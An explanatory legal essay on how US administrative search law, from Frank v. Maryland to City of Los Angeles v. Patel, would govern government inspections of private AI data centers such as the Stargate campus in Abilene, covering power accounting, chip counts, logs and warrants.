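# Administrative inspection law and on-site access to private data centers

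## What a data center inspection is and the two legal questions it raises

Administrative inspection law governs official inspections of private businesses. Lawyers call such an inspection an administrative search, which is an official entry or examination to check compliance with regulations rather than to gather evidence of a crime. Examples include fire inspections of warehouses, safety inspections of factories, and nuclear inspections of power plants. The inspectors usually don't suspect the owner of anything. In the United States, the main limit on these inspections is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which restricts government searches.

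A data center inspection would apply the same kind of power to a building full of computers. Much of the interest in it comes from people who want governments to check whether companies follow rules on artificial intelligence, since companies train and run the largest AI systems in such buildings. Export control officials have a narrower reason to go in, which is to check whether restricted chips are still where the buyer said they would be.

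### The parts of a data center and who controls them

A data center consists mainly of one or more buildings, racks of servers, cooling systems, power distribution units and backup generators (Wiseman 2026). The computing equipment uses half or more of the electricity, and cooling uses much of the rest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*. An AI data center has the same parts, but its servers carry chips specialized for AI, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and a fast internal network lets thousands of those chips work on one job. The machines and the building also produce logs, which are running records of where equipment is, who used it and when.

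OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, gives an idea of the scale. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), an entry in the research group Epoch AI's public directory of AI data centers, lists eight buildings, 824 megawatts of power for computing equipment and a capital cost of $31.2 billion. The site's computing capacity equals that of about a million Nvidia H100 chips, but it has only roughly 400,000 chips because they are newer and faster. That total is based on the developer's disclosed figure of 50,000 per building, reported in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

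No single company controls all of this. Crusoe (2024), the developer, announced that investment funds would sponsor the first two buildings, that Crusoe would design, build and operate them, and that one large tenant had leased all of the space long term. Based on earlier reports, the trade publication Data Center Dynamics identified the tenant as Oracle. Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them.

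| Part of the site | Who controls it at Abilene |
|---|---|
| Land and building | Investors, roughly in the place of a landlord; Crusoe as operator |
| Power equipment and cooling | Crusoe |
| Racks, servers and AI chips | Oracle, as tenant |
| Network between the chips | Probably Oracle |
| Logs | Probably Crusoe for doors, power and cooling; Oracle for the machines; OpenAI for its own training runs |
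| Models, data and code | OpenAI, as cloud customer and AI developer |

The table has to use "probably" because AI companies rent computing from cloud companies under arrangements that are often secret, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* acknowledges, and the rows on the network and logs are inferred from who owns the machines and who uses them. The mix of companies also varies from site to site. Fortune (2026) reported that Crusoe is building two more halls and a power plant for Microsoft beside the OpenAI campus. At two other Stargate sites, SoftBank is to own the hardware instead of Oracle. Other sites are simpler. For example, Epoch AI's general directory lists Meta as the owner of its Prometheus data center. An inspector may therefore need answers from one company or from four.

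### What an inspector might check

The least intrusive check is on electricity, and it may not require anyone to enter a computer hall. One H100 chip draws 700 watts, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses to explain why a site with hundreds of thousands of chips consumes as much power as a small city. The inspector calculates how much power the declared chips should draw and compares that with the site's actual use. If the site uses too much, it may contain undeclared chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey of ways one government could check another's compliance with AI rules, calls this method power accounting. It is among the cheaper methods in the survey.

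To count the chips themselves, inspectors have to go inside the data center. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives the fullest account of how such a visit would run. It is a guide for policymakers that fits each method to the rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls on commercial goods with military uses. Before the visit, the company would hand over its export license, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping records, and the names and credentials of the people who will escort the inspectors. During the visit, inspectors would read the serial numbers of a random sample of chips, compare them with the inventory, photograph what they find, and write up any discrepancy.

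A serial-number sticker alone is weak evidence that a server is genuine. In 2026 federal prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, alleging they conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers stood in for servers that had already left, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should test whether the equipment runs, look for tampered labels and check the credentials of whoever greets them. A stronger but slower test is to verify a powered-on chip's identity using the cryptographic key built into it.

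An inspector can learn from the cabling what the chips are able to do together. Chips training a large model must exchange data constantly and very fast, while chips answering users' questions exchange much less. Crusoe designed the first Abilene buildings to run up to 100,000 GPUs on a single network. A rule against large training runs could require chips to be networked in small groups, say of 128, with fast links inside each group and a low-bandwidth link out of it. Scher and Thiergart think an inspector could verify such a limit through physical access and monitoring, without reading the customer's code.

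Inspectors examine the logs to learn how the equipment was used. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe hypothetical chips that must log their activity, so that inspectors can check that the work matched its declared purpose and that only licensed code ran. They also warn that an operator can falsify a log. Even an accurate log can be commercially sensitive, because it may show which customers used how much computing and when.

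Inspectors could go further still and check the workloads, meaning the jobs run on the chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe devices that would intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with what the operator declared. They also describe re-running part of a declared job on separate trusted machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording data at the link between the data center's clusters and the outside world, which is a natural chokepoint.

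The last category is the model files, which hold the numbers a model has learned in training. Anyone who copies them has, for most purposes, copied the product. An inspector might want them to test whether a model is dangerous, but they are also what an AI developer has most reason to keep from visitors. Encryption may also prevent the data center's operator from reading them and other customer data. Wasil and colleagues suggest a compromise in which inspectors get enough access to establish that no unauthorized training run is under way, but not enough to see exactly what the chips are working on.

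### Why verification researchers want physical access

Outside observers can learn a good deal about a data center. Epoch AI finds data centers in satellite images by their cooling units, backup generators and substations, and estimates computing capacity from the number and size of the fans. Its *Methodology* describes the limits of this approach. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious external fans, yet each can hold tens of thousands of chips. For Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch's model first produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, because the analysts mistook one type of cooling equipment for another. Even an accurate estimate of capacity may not show who uses the chips.

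More sophisticated remote methods are mostly still proposals. Chips that report their own location or activity would have to be secure against a determined owner, and Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the methods they survey need years of research first. They think access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it is labor-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously. On-site inspection has become standard in proposals for international AI agreements. Of eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections, which are triggered by a suspicion.

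The case is weaker for more demanding inspections. Inspectors can count chips today, but working out what a chip computed last month is a research problem, even with physical access to the rack. Avellar and Grunewald also point out that a visit can confirm that the right chips are present only if a record exists of which chips should be there. Baker and colleagues treat inspections for undeclared clusters as a supplement to other methods, such as sensors, network taps and whistleblower programs. Still, sensors and taps have to be installed in the building, and someone the verifier trusts has to be able to examine them there.

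Nearly all of this literature is about treaties between states. Scher and Thiergart note that many of the methods would also work for domestic regulation, and technically that seems right. The legal position is different because a government that agrees to admit foreign inspectors makes a promise on its own behalf, while most data centers belong to private companies with rights against that government.

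### Entry, search and the alternatives

Those rights depend on what the government does. Entry means that an official crosses into a part of the premises closed to the public. A search is the examination that follows, such as opening a rack or reading a log. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a case about workplace safety inspections, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an inspector may observe without a warrant whatever the public can observe, which would include a reception area open to the public.

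An agency can also demand records without visiting the site. An administrative subpoena is a written demand for specified records. It must be limited in scope and relevant to its purpose, and the company can ask a court to review it before facing any penalty for refusing. A reporting duty requires the company to send information regularly, without a new demand each time. Data centers abroad that hold a special US status for receiving controlled chips, called Data Center Validated End Users, must already keep inventory logs and report twice a year, according to Avellar and Grunewald. An agency can obtain a company's inventory through subpoenas and reports, but it cannot tell from them whether the inventory is accurate.

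A private audit is done by someone other than a government official. Avellar and Grunewald propose letting the export agency accredit independent auditors, because the agency has too few staff to visit many sites itself. No such accreditation system exists yet. The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government and people acting for it, so an auditor sent by a customer under an ordinary contract raises no constitutional issue. But an auditor who enters on a regulator's orders may well count as the regulator's agent.

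Inspections also differ in how much warning they give. The two sides agree on the date of a scheduled inspection in advance. A short-notice inspection comes hours or a day after it is announced, and an unannounced one comes without warning. Resident inspectors stay at the site, as some did under START I, the US-Soviet arms control treaty that Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent. The preparation that Avellar and Grunewald describe, which includes rack maps and named escorts, suits a scheduled visit. For an unannounced visit, the agency would need those records on file beforehand, which is a good reason to pair surprise visits with a reporting duty. Less warning also leaves less time to hide things, and the value of surprise is part of the constitutional argument too.

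### The two legal questions

In the 1960s a Seattle fire inspector asked to enter a locked commercial warehouse. He had no warrant and no reason to think anything was wrong inside; the city was canvassing all its buildings. The owner, See, refused, and the city prosecuted him. The fire code allowed the Fire Chief to enter all buildings except the interiors of dwellings "as often as may be necessary." See was convicted and received a suspended fine of $100. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967) because the Constitution did not let the city punish an owner for insisting on a warrant, even though the fire code authorized the inspection.

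Any inspection therefore has to pass two tests: a statute must authorize the agency to enter and examine the premises, and the Constitution must permit the agency to use that power in this way. The warehouse inspection passed the first test but failed the second. In *United States v. Cardiff*, the problem was the statute. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the federal food and drug law did not compel a business to consent to a warrantless inspection, a holding it later cited in a footnote to *See*. Congress amended the law after *Cardiff*. Where no inspection statute applies, an agency needs the owner's consent or some other legal basis.

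What inspectors may examine depends on the wording of the statute. The workplace safety law in *Barlow's* lets them examine "structures, machines, apparatus, devices, equipment, and materials" and question employees in private, for the purposes of that law. Similar words in a law about AI chips would clearly cover racks and cables, but much less clearly a customer's model stored on the machines. A legislature that wanted inspectors to see such models would do better to say so in the statute.

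The second question arises under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people's security in their persons, houses, papers and effects against unreasonable searches and seizures. A warrant requires probable cause, supported by a sworn statement, and must describe in particular the place to search and the persons or things to seize. The text mentions houses but not warehouses, and Seattle argued that a business deserved less protection than a home. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a businessman, like a person at home, has a right to go about his affairs free from unreasonable official entries. In *Barlow's* the Court added a historical reason, that colonial merchants had been among those most offended by British officials who searched their premises for breaches of the revenue laws. In *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978) the Court said that the amendment covers health, fire and building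 inspectors as well as police, even on a routine periodic visit.

Officials can still inspect businesses, and the Court said in *See* that they may reasonably do so in many more situations than they may inspect private homes. When an owner objects, officials usually get in with an administrative warrant, which a judge can issue based on a neutral inspection plan instead of suspicion about the particular site. At a place like Abilene, though, several owners may object. A demand to read the power meter concerns Crusoe, one to count chips also concerns Oracle, and one to open the model files concerns OpenAI most of all.

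## The warrant requirement for regulatory inspections

American inspectors long worked without warrants. Maryland had let its officers enter ships, shops and homes since colonial times, at first to enforce standards for packing tobacco and later to maintain sewers and protect public health. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this practice in *Frank v. Maryland* (1959) but reversed course in 1967, adopting the administrative warrant as a compromise.

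### Frank v. Maryland and the case for warrantless inspection

In February 1958 a Baltimore resident complained of rats in her basement, and a city health inspector named Gentry looked for the source among the neighboring houses. Behind one badly decayed house he found about half a ton of rodent feces mixed with straw and trash. Gentry had no search warrant, and the owner, Frank, refused to let him into the basement. Gentry came back the next day with two police officers, got no answer when he knocked, and swore out a warrant for Frank's arrest. A court fined Frank $20 for refusing the inspection.

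The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the majority, saw two interests behind the constitutional limits on searches. People have an interest in privacy, which lets them shut the door on officials, and an interest in self-protection, which lets them resist a search for evidence to use against them. He thought the great historical fights had been over self-protection. A health inspection hardly threatened that interest, because the city would only tell the owner to clean up. The inspection touched "at most upon the periphery" of what the Constitution protected. Baltimore had also limited its inspectors, who needed grounds to suspect a nuisance, had to come in the daytime and could not force the door. Frankfurter also gave heavy weight to the age of the city's rule, which dated from 1801.

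He also rejected the compromise that the Court would later adopt, a warrant for periodic inspections that did not depend on suspicion, calling it a "synthetic search warrant." He reasoned that if the Constitution required a warrant at all, judges could not relax the conditions for issuing one.

Dissenting in *Frank v. Maryland* (1959), Justice William O. Douglas thought the time since the last inspection might justify a warrant in some cases. He also thought that Gentry, the Baltimore health inspector, had plenty of evidence and a whole day to show it to a judge. When asked why he could not have inspected an hour or two later, Gentry had replied that he had to release two students at 3:00 and be in the office by 3:30. A warrant rule would not have burdened Baltimore much, since the health department carried out 36,119 inspections in 1958 and prosecuted only about one person a year for refusing.

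### Camara, See and the turn to warrants

*Frank v. Maryland* remained the leading authority until the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Camara v. Municipal Court of the City and County of San Francisco* in 1967. In November 1963 an inspector arrived at a San Francisco apartment building for its annual check. The manager told him that Camara, who leased the ground floor, was living in the back of it, which the inspector believed the building's occupancy permit did not allow. Camara would not let him in without a warrant. Inspectors tried twice more that month, relying on a section of the housing code that let city employees enter any building at reasonable times. Camara still refused, and the city charged him with an offense that carried a fine of up to $500 and up to six months in jail.

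Justice Byron White, writing for the majority, agreed with Frankfurter that a housing inspection is less hostile than a police search. But he found it strange to give people full protection only when the police suspect them of a crime. He also doubted that inspections were as remote from criminal law as Frankfurter had supposed, since cities enforced their housing codes through prosecution and Camara faced jail for refusing an inspection.

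White's main concern was the inspector's discretion at the door. Under the old system, occupants could find out whether the city's program required inspecting their rooms, and how far the inspector could lawfully go once inside, only by refusing entry and risking a conviction. A judge could settle these questions beforehand without reconsidering the city's decision to inspect the whole area. White then asked whether the burden of getting a warrant was likely to frustrate the purpose of the search, and noted that nobody had argued it would for fire, health and housing codes.

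The building's manager had let the inspectors into the common areas, but San Francisco did not argue that this consent covered Camara's rooms. The same problem would arise at the Abilene campus, where Crusoe could admit an inspector to the building, but its consent might not extend to racks that Oracle controls.

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *See*, the Seattle warehouse case, on the same day, and applied the warrant rule to the parts of a business that are closed to the public. It reasoned from subpoena law that because a business can challenge a written demand for its books before facing any penalty, it should have the same protection when an official wants to enter.

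Justice Tom Clark dissented in both cases. He predicted that magistrates would issue the new warrants with a "rubber stamp" and that refusals would overwhelm the system. San Francisco inspectors had met fewer than ten refusals in a year under an ordinance that required people to admit them. In Portland, Oregon, where home inspections were voluntary, occupants refused 2,540 of 16,171 times, or about one in six. Clark's worry about refusals was reasonable in 1967, but eleven years later the government could not show that businesses were widely refusing workplace inspections, so his forecast seems to have been too pessimistic, at least for businesses.

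### Probable cause without suspicion

Camara argued that, besides getting a warrant, the inspector should have to show probable cause to believe that his particular rooms violated the code. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because whether a search is reasonable depends on the government's purpose. Police looking for stolen goods can justify entering only the building where they are likely to find them, but a housing inspector aims to bring every building up to a minimum standard. Many hazards, such as faulty wiring, are invisible from the street, and specialists agreed that only periodic inspection of all buildings would catch them. The Court weighed that need against the intrusion, which it considered limited because the inspections were impersonal and did not aim to uncover crime.

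Probable cause for an administrative warrant exists if the site meets "reasonable legislative or administrative standards" for inspection. These standards can be based on how much time has passed, the type of building or the condition of the area. The inspector does not have to know anything about conditions inside.

In *Barlow's*, a 1978 workplace safety case, the U.S. Supreme Court described how an agency could justify a warrant to inspect a business. The agency could choose sites under a general plan based on neutral sources, such as the number of employees in each industry across an area and how often the agency wants to visit. The judge must confirm that the inspection is reasonable, that a statute authorizes it and that the agency chose the site under specific neutral criteria. The warrant also informs the owner of the limits of the search.

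Justice John Paul Stevens objected to this in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). He argued that the Fourth Amendment forbids warrants without probable cause, which routine inspections by definition lack. He would have dropped the warrant and asked only whether the inspection program was reasonable. The amendment's text strongly supports his argument. Still, the majority's scheme usefully has a judge check that the inspector did not choose the business out of spite or on a whim.

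### A neutral plan for the Abilene campus

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, already runs a plan that could serve as a model. Under *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025), OSHA uses injury figures that employers must submit to identify workplaces with high injury rates and those where a high rate keeps rising. It also randomly samples employers that failed to report, as well as employers with low rates to check that they are reporting honestly. Software then draws sites at random in batches of 5 to 50. A local office can visit the sites in any convenient order, but it must finish the batch and may not assemble one by hand. The program produced 652 inspections between April 2023 and December 2024.

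Suppose Congress passed a law on AI chips that covered every data center with more than 100 megawatts of computing equipment. Operators and tenants would have to file chip inventories and power readings, and an agency could enter to check them. The agency might adopt this plan:

- Inspectors visit every covered site once in each calendar year, in an order that software draws at random.
- A site gets an extra visit if it fails to file, or if it uses over 10 percent more power than its declared chips should draw.
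- Staff cannot add, skip or move a site without recording a reason that the plan allows.

At Abilene, 824 megawatts for roughly 400,000 chips is about 2 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the surrounding equipment. The threshold of a 10 percent excess would be about 82 megawatts, enough for some 40,000 undeclared chips. The annual visit would have to catch anything smaller.

Suppose that Abilene's filings are in order, the software draws it for inspection in March, and Crusoe turns the inspectors away. The agency would apply to a magistrate judge for a warrant, with a sworn statement that attaches the plan and the software's output and shows that the campus is above the threshold and has not yet had its inspection that year. The proposed warrant would name the eight buildings and limit the inspectors to reading the power meters and checking the serial numbers of, say, 2,000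 randomly chosen chips. It would identify Oracle as well as Crusoe, since Oracle controls the racks. Under *Camara* and *Barlow's*, the application should succeed even if the judge has no reason to think that either company has broken the law.

The case for a warrant would be much weaker if an official had picked Abilene because the campus was in the news. A plan that covers only a few very large sites may also look as if the agency wrote it with one company in mind, which is a good reason to visit all of them at a fixed frequency instead of sampling. The Court in *Camara* relied partly on how little a housing inspection intrudes, and counting chips is comparable. Reading a customer's model is far more intrusive, and a judge might reasonably want more justification than that the site is due for inspection.

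### Barlow's and the problem of surprise

On September 11, 1975, an OSHA inspector entered the customer area of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho, and asked to see the working areas. Bill Barlow, the president, asked whether anyone had complained about the company. Nobody had; the company had turned up in the agency's selection process. Barlow then asked for a warrant, and refused to let the inspector in without one. Three months later the government got a court order requiring Barlow to admit the inspector. He refused again and sued to stop the searches.

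The government's best argument was that inspections needed surprise, because the safety law covered many details that an owner could fix or disguise while an inspector got a warrant. Some workplace dangers, however, are structural and cannot be hidden quickly. Judges could avoid the delay by issuing warrants ex parte, meaning without notice to the business, but the government worried that using them routinely would strain the courts and the agency.

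The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–3 for Barlow. It expected most businesses to consent to inspection without a warrant. It also noted that the Labor Department's own regulation required an inspector who was refused entry to report to a superior, who would seek a court order if necessary. The government had accepted that delay, and the law had apparently worked well enough. The Court also did not see why inspectors would lose the element of surprise if they got an ex parte warrant after a refusal and returned without further notice.

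That last reply answers only part of the objection. An owner who turns an inspector away knows that another visit is likely, though not when. In a data center, the effect of that warning would depend on what the inspectors wanted to see. A company could hardly remove 40,000 installed chips in an afternoon, but it might alter a log in seconds. To preserve full surprise, the agency needs a warrant before its first visit. The Court had recognized in a footnote to *See* that surprise may be crucial when inspecting a business, and it left open whether officials could get warrants in advance.

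After *Barlow's*, a federal appeals court held that OSHA's regulation, as worded, did not authorize the agency to seek warrants ex parte, and OSHA (1980) rewrote it. The current text, as reproduced by FindLaw, makes ex parte warrants the preferred form whenever the agency has to compel entry. Officials can apply before the first visit if, for example, the employer has refused inspectors in the past, the site is far from the local office, or the inspection needs special equipment or experts. Most data center inspections would meet the last condition because they would need experts.

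OSHA also generally forbids its staff to warn employers of a visit. According to OSHA's *Advance notice of inspections*, the exceptions include inspections that need special preparations or the help of certain personnel. An agency inspecting data centers would be tempted to use both exceptions, since its inspectors would want someone present who knows the server racks. It could avoid giving notice by requiring sites to keep a qualified escort on call at all times.

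### Patel and review before punishment

The U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned inspections of records rather than buildings. Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name and address, vehicle, room, rate and method of payment, keep the information for 90 days, and show it to any police officer who asked. A hotel owner who refused committed a misdemeanor and risked a $1,000 fine and six months in jail. A group of motel operators and a lodging association sued, challenging the inspection rule as a whole rather than any particular search.

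The hotel owners won in the Supreme Court by five votes to four. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote for the majority that, without consent or an emergency, the target of an administrative search must have a chance to obtain precompliance review, in which a neutral decision-maker considers the demand before the target faces a penalty for refusing. Los Angeles offered no such chance. An officer could arrest an owner on the spot for refusing, even if police had searched the hotel ten times a day for three months without finding a violation. The Court also declined to treat hotels as a closely regulated industry, for which the rules are looser.

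In practice the requirement is fairly light. A hearing takes place only if the business objects. An officer in the field can issue an administrative subpoena on a simple form, without probable cause. A business that suspects an improper motive can ask an administrative law judge to cancel it. Federal agencies had about 335 separate subpoena powers in 2002, according to a Justice Department report that the Court cited.

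Los Angeles objected that any pause would give hotels time to falsify their registers. The Court answered that police who want surprise can get an ex parte warrant, and that an officer who reasonably suspects a hotel will tamper with its register can guard it until the hearing, which should not take long. The majority compared guarding the register with an earlier ruling that let police hold a cell phone while they applied for a warrant to search it. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought these measures would be unworkable in a city with about 2,000 hotels. The majority replied that police would rarely need them, because most owners would cooperate.

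Scalia's objection has less force for data centers, because there are far fewer large ones than there are hotels in Los Angeles. But tampering is harder to prevent. An officer can stand beside a hotel register at the reception desk, while data center staff may be able to change server logs from another city. An inspector might instead have the company copy the logs and seal the copy until the hearing. That seems close to holding a phone without searching it, although the Court did not discuss such a case. A statute could also require companies to store their logs from the start in a form that nobody can edit.

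*Patel* does not mean that a subpoena is enough to enter the server floor, because the hotel ordinance let police look at a register and, as Scalia noted, did not authorize them to enter any nonpublic area. *See* required a warrant procedure for entry to the closed parts of a business. An agency that wants both logs and access to the racks is better off using a subpoena for the logs and a warrant for the racks.

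### Criminal searches, emergencies and outside observation

The lower standard of probable cause applies only to inspections that are genuinely administrative. In May 2025 the government asked the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in Galveston, for an administrative warrant to let Immigration and Customs Enforcement agents search locked rooms at a private business, seize people who were in the country unlawfully, and investigate whether the business had a practice of employing them. Magistrate Judge Andrew Edison refused in *In re Sealed Search Warrant Application*, observing that such warrants traditionally let regulatory agencies inspect records or search for hazards and violations.

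The government had some support in *Blackie's House of Beef v. Castillo* (1981), in which the federal appeals court in Washington approved a similar warrant. What lawyers still call a "Blackie's warrant" lets agents enter nonpublic business areas to look for people who may be removable from the country, according to Littler's *Understanding ICE Warrants*. Edison thought the case no longer applied because the law had changed so much. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, he reasoned that employers faced no penalties for hiring unauthorized workers in 1981 but have faced civil and criminal penalties since 1986, which made the proposed search "inherently criminal." He also found the request far too broad and held that officials cannot use an administrative warrant to search for and seize people at all. He denied a second, similar application in June.

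One magistrate judge made this decision, and other courts need not follow it. His first reason may also be too broad. The Supreme Court acknowledged in *Camara* that cities enforce fire, health and housing codes through criminal prosecution, yet it still allowed administrative warrants for those inspections. The possibility of a criminal penalty therefore cannot by itself rule out such warrants. His objections to the breadth of the search and to seizing people are stronger.

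The distinction between administrative and criminal searches matters for data centers because violating export controls can be a crime. A scheduled chip count would probably remain administrative even if it revealed that chips were missing. Agents who already suspected smuggling and entered to gather evidence for a prosecution would need a criminal search warrant. The Supreme Court drew a similar line for fire investigations in *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978). Officials who return to a burned building to find out how the fire started can use an administrative warrant, but they need a criminal warrant once they are looking for evidence of arson.

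In an emergency, officials may not need a warrant of either sort. *Camara* preserved older cases on emergency action, which involved spoiled food, smallpox vaccination, quarantine and tubercular cattle. Firefighters could certainly enter a burning data center, but an annual chip count is not nearly as urgent. A government that feared a dangerous AI training run was under way might have a better argument, but it would probably have to explain why it could not get a warrant first, especially where judges take applications by phone.

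Officials also need no warrant for observation that does not count as a search. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Environmental Protection Agency had inspected power plants at Dow's 2,000-acre chemical complex in Midland, Michigan, with the company's consent. When Dow refused a second inspection, the agency hired a commercial photographer, without seeking a warrant, to fly over the site in lawful airspace with a precision mapping camera. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that taking the photographs was not a search, because for aerial observation the open areas of an industrial complex were more like an open field than the surroundings of a home. It cautioned that using highly sophisticated equipment not generally available to the public, such as satellite technology, might require a warrant. Satellite images are now widely sold, so a regulator would very likely not need a warrant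 to use them to count the cooling fans on a data center's roof.

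## The exception for closely regulated industries

In a few industries, officials can inspect a business without a warrant and without giving it a chance to object first. Courts call these industries closely or pervasively regulated. They reason that people who enter a heavily supervised trade know inspectors will come, so they cannot reasonably expect privacy from inspections. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, the 2015 hotel register case, the U.S. Supreme Court counted only four such industries: liquor, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards. Lower courts have added many more.

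### Liquor, firearms, mines and junkyards

In *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), federal agents suspected a New York caterer of breaking the liquor tax laws and asked to see its locked storeroom. The company's president asked whether they had a warrant and refused to unlock the room. The agents had no warrant, but one of them broke the lock and they seized bottles of liquor. The tax statute let officials enter, in the daytime, any place where taxable goods were made or kept. A separate provision set a $500 fine for refusing to admit them.

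Governments in England and the American colonies had supervised the liquor trade since before the Fourth Amendment existed. The Supreme Court therefore held in *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* that Congress had broad power to write inspection rules for the trade, including rules that did not require a warrant. Colonnade still won because Congress had chosen to fine owners who refused inspection and had not authorized agents to break in.

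An inspection statute can punish a business owner for refusing entry without allowing agents to force their way in. The Constitution protected See, the Seattle warehouse owner, from punishment for insisting on a warrant, but it does not protect a liquor dealer in the same way. If the dealer keeps the door locked, however, agents need a warrant or a statute that clearly authorizes forced entry.

*United States v. Biswell* (1972) extended the exception to firearms, which had a much shorter history of federal regulation than liquor. A Treasury agent visited a pawnshop whose owner held a federal license to sell sporting guns. When the owner asked about a warrant, the agent showed him the inspection statute, and the owner unlocked a storeroom containing two sawed-off rifles that he was not licensed to possess. The Court upheld the search because inspecting gun dealers was important for preventing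 violent crime and would not work without surprise, since a dealer can hide a gun much faster than a building owner can fix a structural defect. The statute also allowed agents to enter only during business hours and to examine only the required records and the guns and ammunition in stock. Since the statute made the inspection lawful, the Court did not need to decide whether the owner had consented.

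The mining case, *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), began when a company turned a federal inspector away from its stone quarry. Quarries lacked the liquor trade's long history of supervision. The Court held that history matters but is not essential, because otherwise a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never qualify for the exception. It relied on how thorough and regular the regulation was. The mine safety law set detailed standards and required regular inspections, at least four a year for underground mines. It did not allow forced entry. If an owner refused an inspection, the government had to ask a federal court for an order, and the owner could argue at the hearing that the inspection went too far or ask for protection of trade secrets.

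In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers visited a Brooklyn junkyard and asked the owner for his license and the log of vehicles and parts that state law required him to keep. He had neither. They then checked serial numbers in the yard and found stolen vehicles. The state's rules for businesses that dismantle cars were fairly new, but the Court treated such businesses as a branch of the junk trade, which governments had long regulated. It also held that a regulatory inspection is not unlawful just because police officers carry it out or because it may uncover a crime.

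*Burger* is the most permissive of the four decisions. As Justice Antonin Scalia later pointed out, the rules that made junkyards closely regulated mostly required them to hold a license, display it and keep an inventory. Many ordinary businesses have similar duties.

### The two-step test

*Burger* also combined the earlier reasoning into the test that courts still use. A court first decides whether the industry is closely regulated by looking at how long governments have regulated it, how comprehensive the rules are, and whether other states or cities have similar ones. The rules have to be specific enough to the industry that an owner would expect periodic inspections. Minimum wage laws do not count, since they apply to nearly everyone. If the industry is not closely regulated, the business is entitled to the usual warrant or precompliance review.

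If the industry is closely regulated, a warrantless inspection is still reasonable only if it meets three conditions:

1. The government has a substantial interest behind the regulatory scheme.
2. Inspecting without a warrant is necessary to make the scheme work.
3. The statute's inspection program is certain and regular enough to be an adequate substitute for a warrant.

The government rarely loses on the first condition. The second usually depends on whether inspectors need surprise, which depends on how easily an owner could hide or fix a violation if warned. To meet the third, the statute must serve the two main functions of a warrant by giving the owner notice that the inspection is lawful and what it covers, and by limiting the inspector's discretion over time, place and scope.

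The four statutes that the Supreme Court accepted constrained inspectors in different ways. The gun law limited when agents could inspect and what they could examine. The junkyard law limited officers to the required records and the vehicles and parts those records covered. The mine law gave inspectors a broad right of entry "to, upon, or through" any mine, but it fixed a minimum number of visits. A statute can therefore give inspectors broad discretion in one respect if it limits them enough in others, although the Court has never said how broad that discretion can be.

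### How Patel narrowed the first step

Los Angeles argued in *Patel* that it did not have to offer precompliance review because hotels were closely regulated. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's majority opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this, partly because hotels, unlike the four accepted industries, do not inherently pose "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare." Criminals can misuse hotels, as they can almost any commercial building.

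The city also noted that hotels must have a license, collect taxes, post their rates and change the linen between guests. Sotomayor answered that every business in Los Angeles needs a license, and that the other rules did not form a comprehensive scheme. Accepting rules this general as enough would "permit what has always been a narrow exception to swallow the rule." She also found the historical evidence weak. A 1786 Massachusetts law required innkeepers to provide lodging for travelers and hay for their horses, but that did not mean officials could search the inn.

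The majority added that the ordinance would have failed even if hotels were closely regulated. Police could get ex parte warrants, so warrantless inspections were unnecessary, and the ordinance did not limit which hotels officers searched or how often.

Scalia dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas. He thought the count of four industries showed only which cases the Supreme Court had chosen to hear. Since *Colonnade*, the Court had rejected the "closely regulated" label only once, in *Barlow's*, while lower courts had applied it to pharmacies, nursing homes, jewelers and rabbit dealers. In his view, the exception depended on whether people entering the business expected close oversight. It had never depended on danger, since caterers that serve alcohol are not especially dangerous.

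By that standard, he considered hotels an easy case. In 1788 Massachusetts still let local officers search public houses every Sabbath without a warrant, and at least 41 states had cities with register laws like the one in Los Angeles. He also thought the majority had made the second condition much harder to meet without saying so. He argued that officials could have used ex parte warrants in all four earlier cases, so if that option makes warrantless inspection unnecessary, those cases were wrongly decided too. He also pointed out that the mine law required at least four visits a year but set no maximum, so it would have permitted ten a day.

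Scalia was right that physical danger does not explain the earlier cases. The majority itself described junkyards as the main market for stolen cars, which makes them a risk to the public but hardly dangerous places. "Risk to the public welfare" is therefore a flexible standard, and the majority did not say how much risk is enough or whether extensive regulation could make up for a low risk. Scalia's objection about ex parte warrants is also strong, and the majority did not fully answer it. But the majority opinion is the law, and it clearly requires more than a long list of rules.

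### The lower courts' longer list

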